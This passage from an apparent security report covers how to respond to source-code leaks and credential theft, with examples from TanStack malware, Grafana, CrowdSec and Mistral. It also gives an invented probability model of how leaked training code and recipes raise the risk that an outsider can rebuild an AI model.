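The first two steps often have to happen together, because a thief can copy many repositories while somebody is still saving logs. On an infected machine, the order can matter. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a program in the TanStack malware checked every 60 seconds whether a stolen GitHub token still worked. If someone had cancelled the token, the program could try to erase the user's files, including evidence. Switching the laptop off before cancelling its tokens takes only seconds and keeps the program from doing this. Investigators lose whatever was only in memory, but they can later copy the disk without restarting the malware.

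Replacing secrets requires a complete list, since missing even one can let the intruder keep access. Grafana Labs missed one token in its first round, and Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reports that this extended the attacker's access to private repositories. The list can be long. GitGuardian says private repositories contain six times as many credentials as public ones, perhaps because programmers are less careful when they don't expect outsiders to look. New credentials should never go onto a machine that may still be infected.

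CrowdSec's first announcement shows why a company should be cautious about what it says before it has finished checking. On 17 September, a day after the warning, CrowdSec (2026) said that no names or client data had leaked. The next day it reported that the files contained the email addresses of 83 users and the names and email addresses of 51 potential investors from 2020. Publishing quickly and correcting the mistake a day later were both reasonable, but the company could have said that it had found no personal data so far, as it did about usable credentials.

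### What takedowns can do

A takedown notice asks a website to remove copied material. It makes the code harder to find, which discourages casual copying and may keep some copies out of the training data of future AI models. It can also help in a later trade-secret case by showing that the owner acted quickly. But a notice can't erase files people have already downloaded, and some sites ignore notices, as happened with copies of Claude Code. A notice also tends to confirm that the code is genuine.

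In October 2026, a CrowdSec data scientist wrote that "the Internet never forgets" and that several people were already dissecting the leaked code (*5 years of CrowdSec Data Science*). After a leak, a company should send notices promptly but assume that any serious rival has a copy.

### Repeating the reconstruction estimate

Incident response usually ends when the leak is fixed. A company worried that a thief could reconstruct its code also has to work out which parts the thief still lacks, and how much more valuable those parts are to someone who already has the others.

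Once the training code leaks in the invented AND-OR tree example, the company raises the probability that an attacker has it from 0.10 to 1. The total probability rises from about 2.0% to about 5.7%, the same as with the shared account, because anyone who gets the recipe now has the code too. The leak also changes which defence helps most.

| Further change | Before the code leaks | After the code leaks |
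|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 5.7% |
| Nobody can steal the weights | 0.4% | 4.1% |
| Nobody can get the training recipe | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| The training recipe leaks | 5.7% | 42% |

After the leak, securing the recipe reduces the risk most, although securing the weights would have done so before. Securing the recipe now removes about four percentage points of risk instead of 0.4. The company should move the recipe to separate accounts, let fewer people read it, replace any credentials that give access to it and put decoys beside it. These measures are more urgent if the thief got in through an account that could also read the recipe.

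The last row shows why companies need to assess old and new leaks together. Losing either the code or the recipe raises the total to 5.7%, but losing both raises it to 42%, and the main remaining obstacle is then whether the outsider has enough computing power. Two investigators, each examining only one of the leaks, could both report a fairly small problem. A permanent register would prevent this by listing every leaked item with its version, the date and who is likely to have it.

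The register also helps when somebody offers stolen code for sale a second time, as happened to Mistral. Amir suggests checking for files dated after the first theft, or secrets that still worked after the clean-up. If there are neither, the offer is probably a resale and the estimate stays the same. If there are either, the thief probably has newer code, and the company may have left a way in.

Setting an input to 1 is right when anyone can download the code. If one thief has sold it privately to one buyer, the 5.7% estimate applies to that buyer, and the estimate for other outsiders may still be close to 2.0%. The company rarely knows who bought the code or whether they will resell it, so using the higher number is safer when deciding what to protect.

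The inputs for parts related to the leaked one may also need to change. For example, comments and old experiments in the training code might reveal some of the recipe. If they raised the outsider's chance of getting the recipe from 0.10 to 0.20, the total would rise to about 9.7%.

CrowdSec similarly argued that the stolen code could do it little harm because its product depends on the size of its network, which code can't reproduce. The company has an interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound if a copy of the software is of little use without the network's data. The leak did expose the thresholds for adding an address to the blocklist, such as how many detections the algorithm requires. According to The Hacker News, CrowdSec says it can change those thresholds and often does.

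An AI company can likewise change some leaked details, such as the rules that block suspicious requests to its models. But changing a leaked training method doesn't stop the thief from using the old version. The input for that version should stay at 1 until the method no longer gives anyone an advantage.
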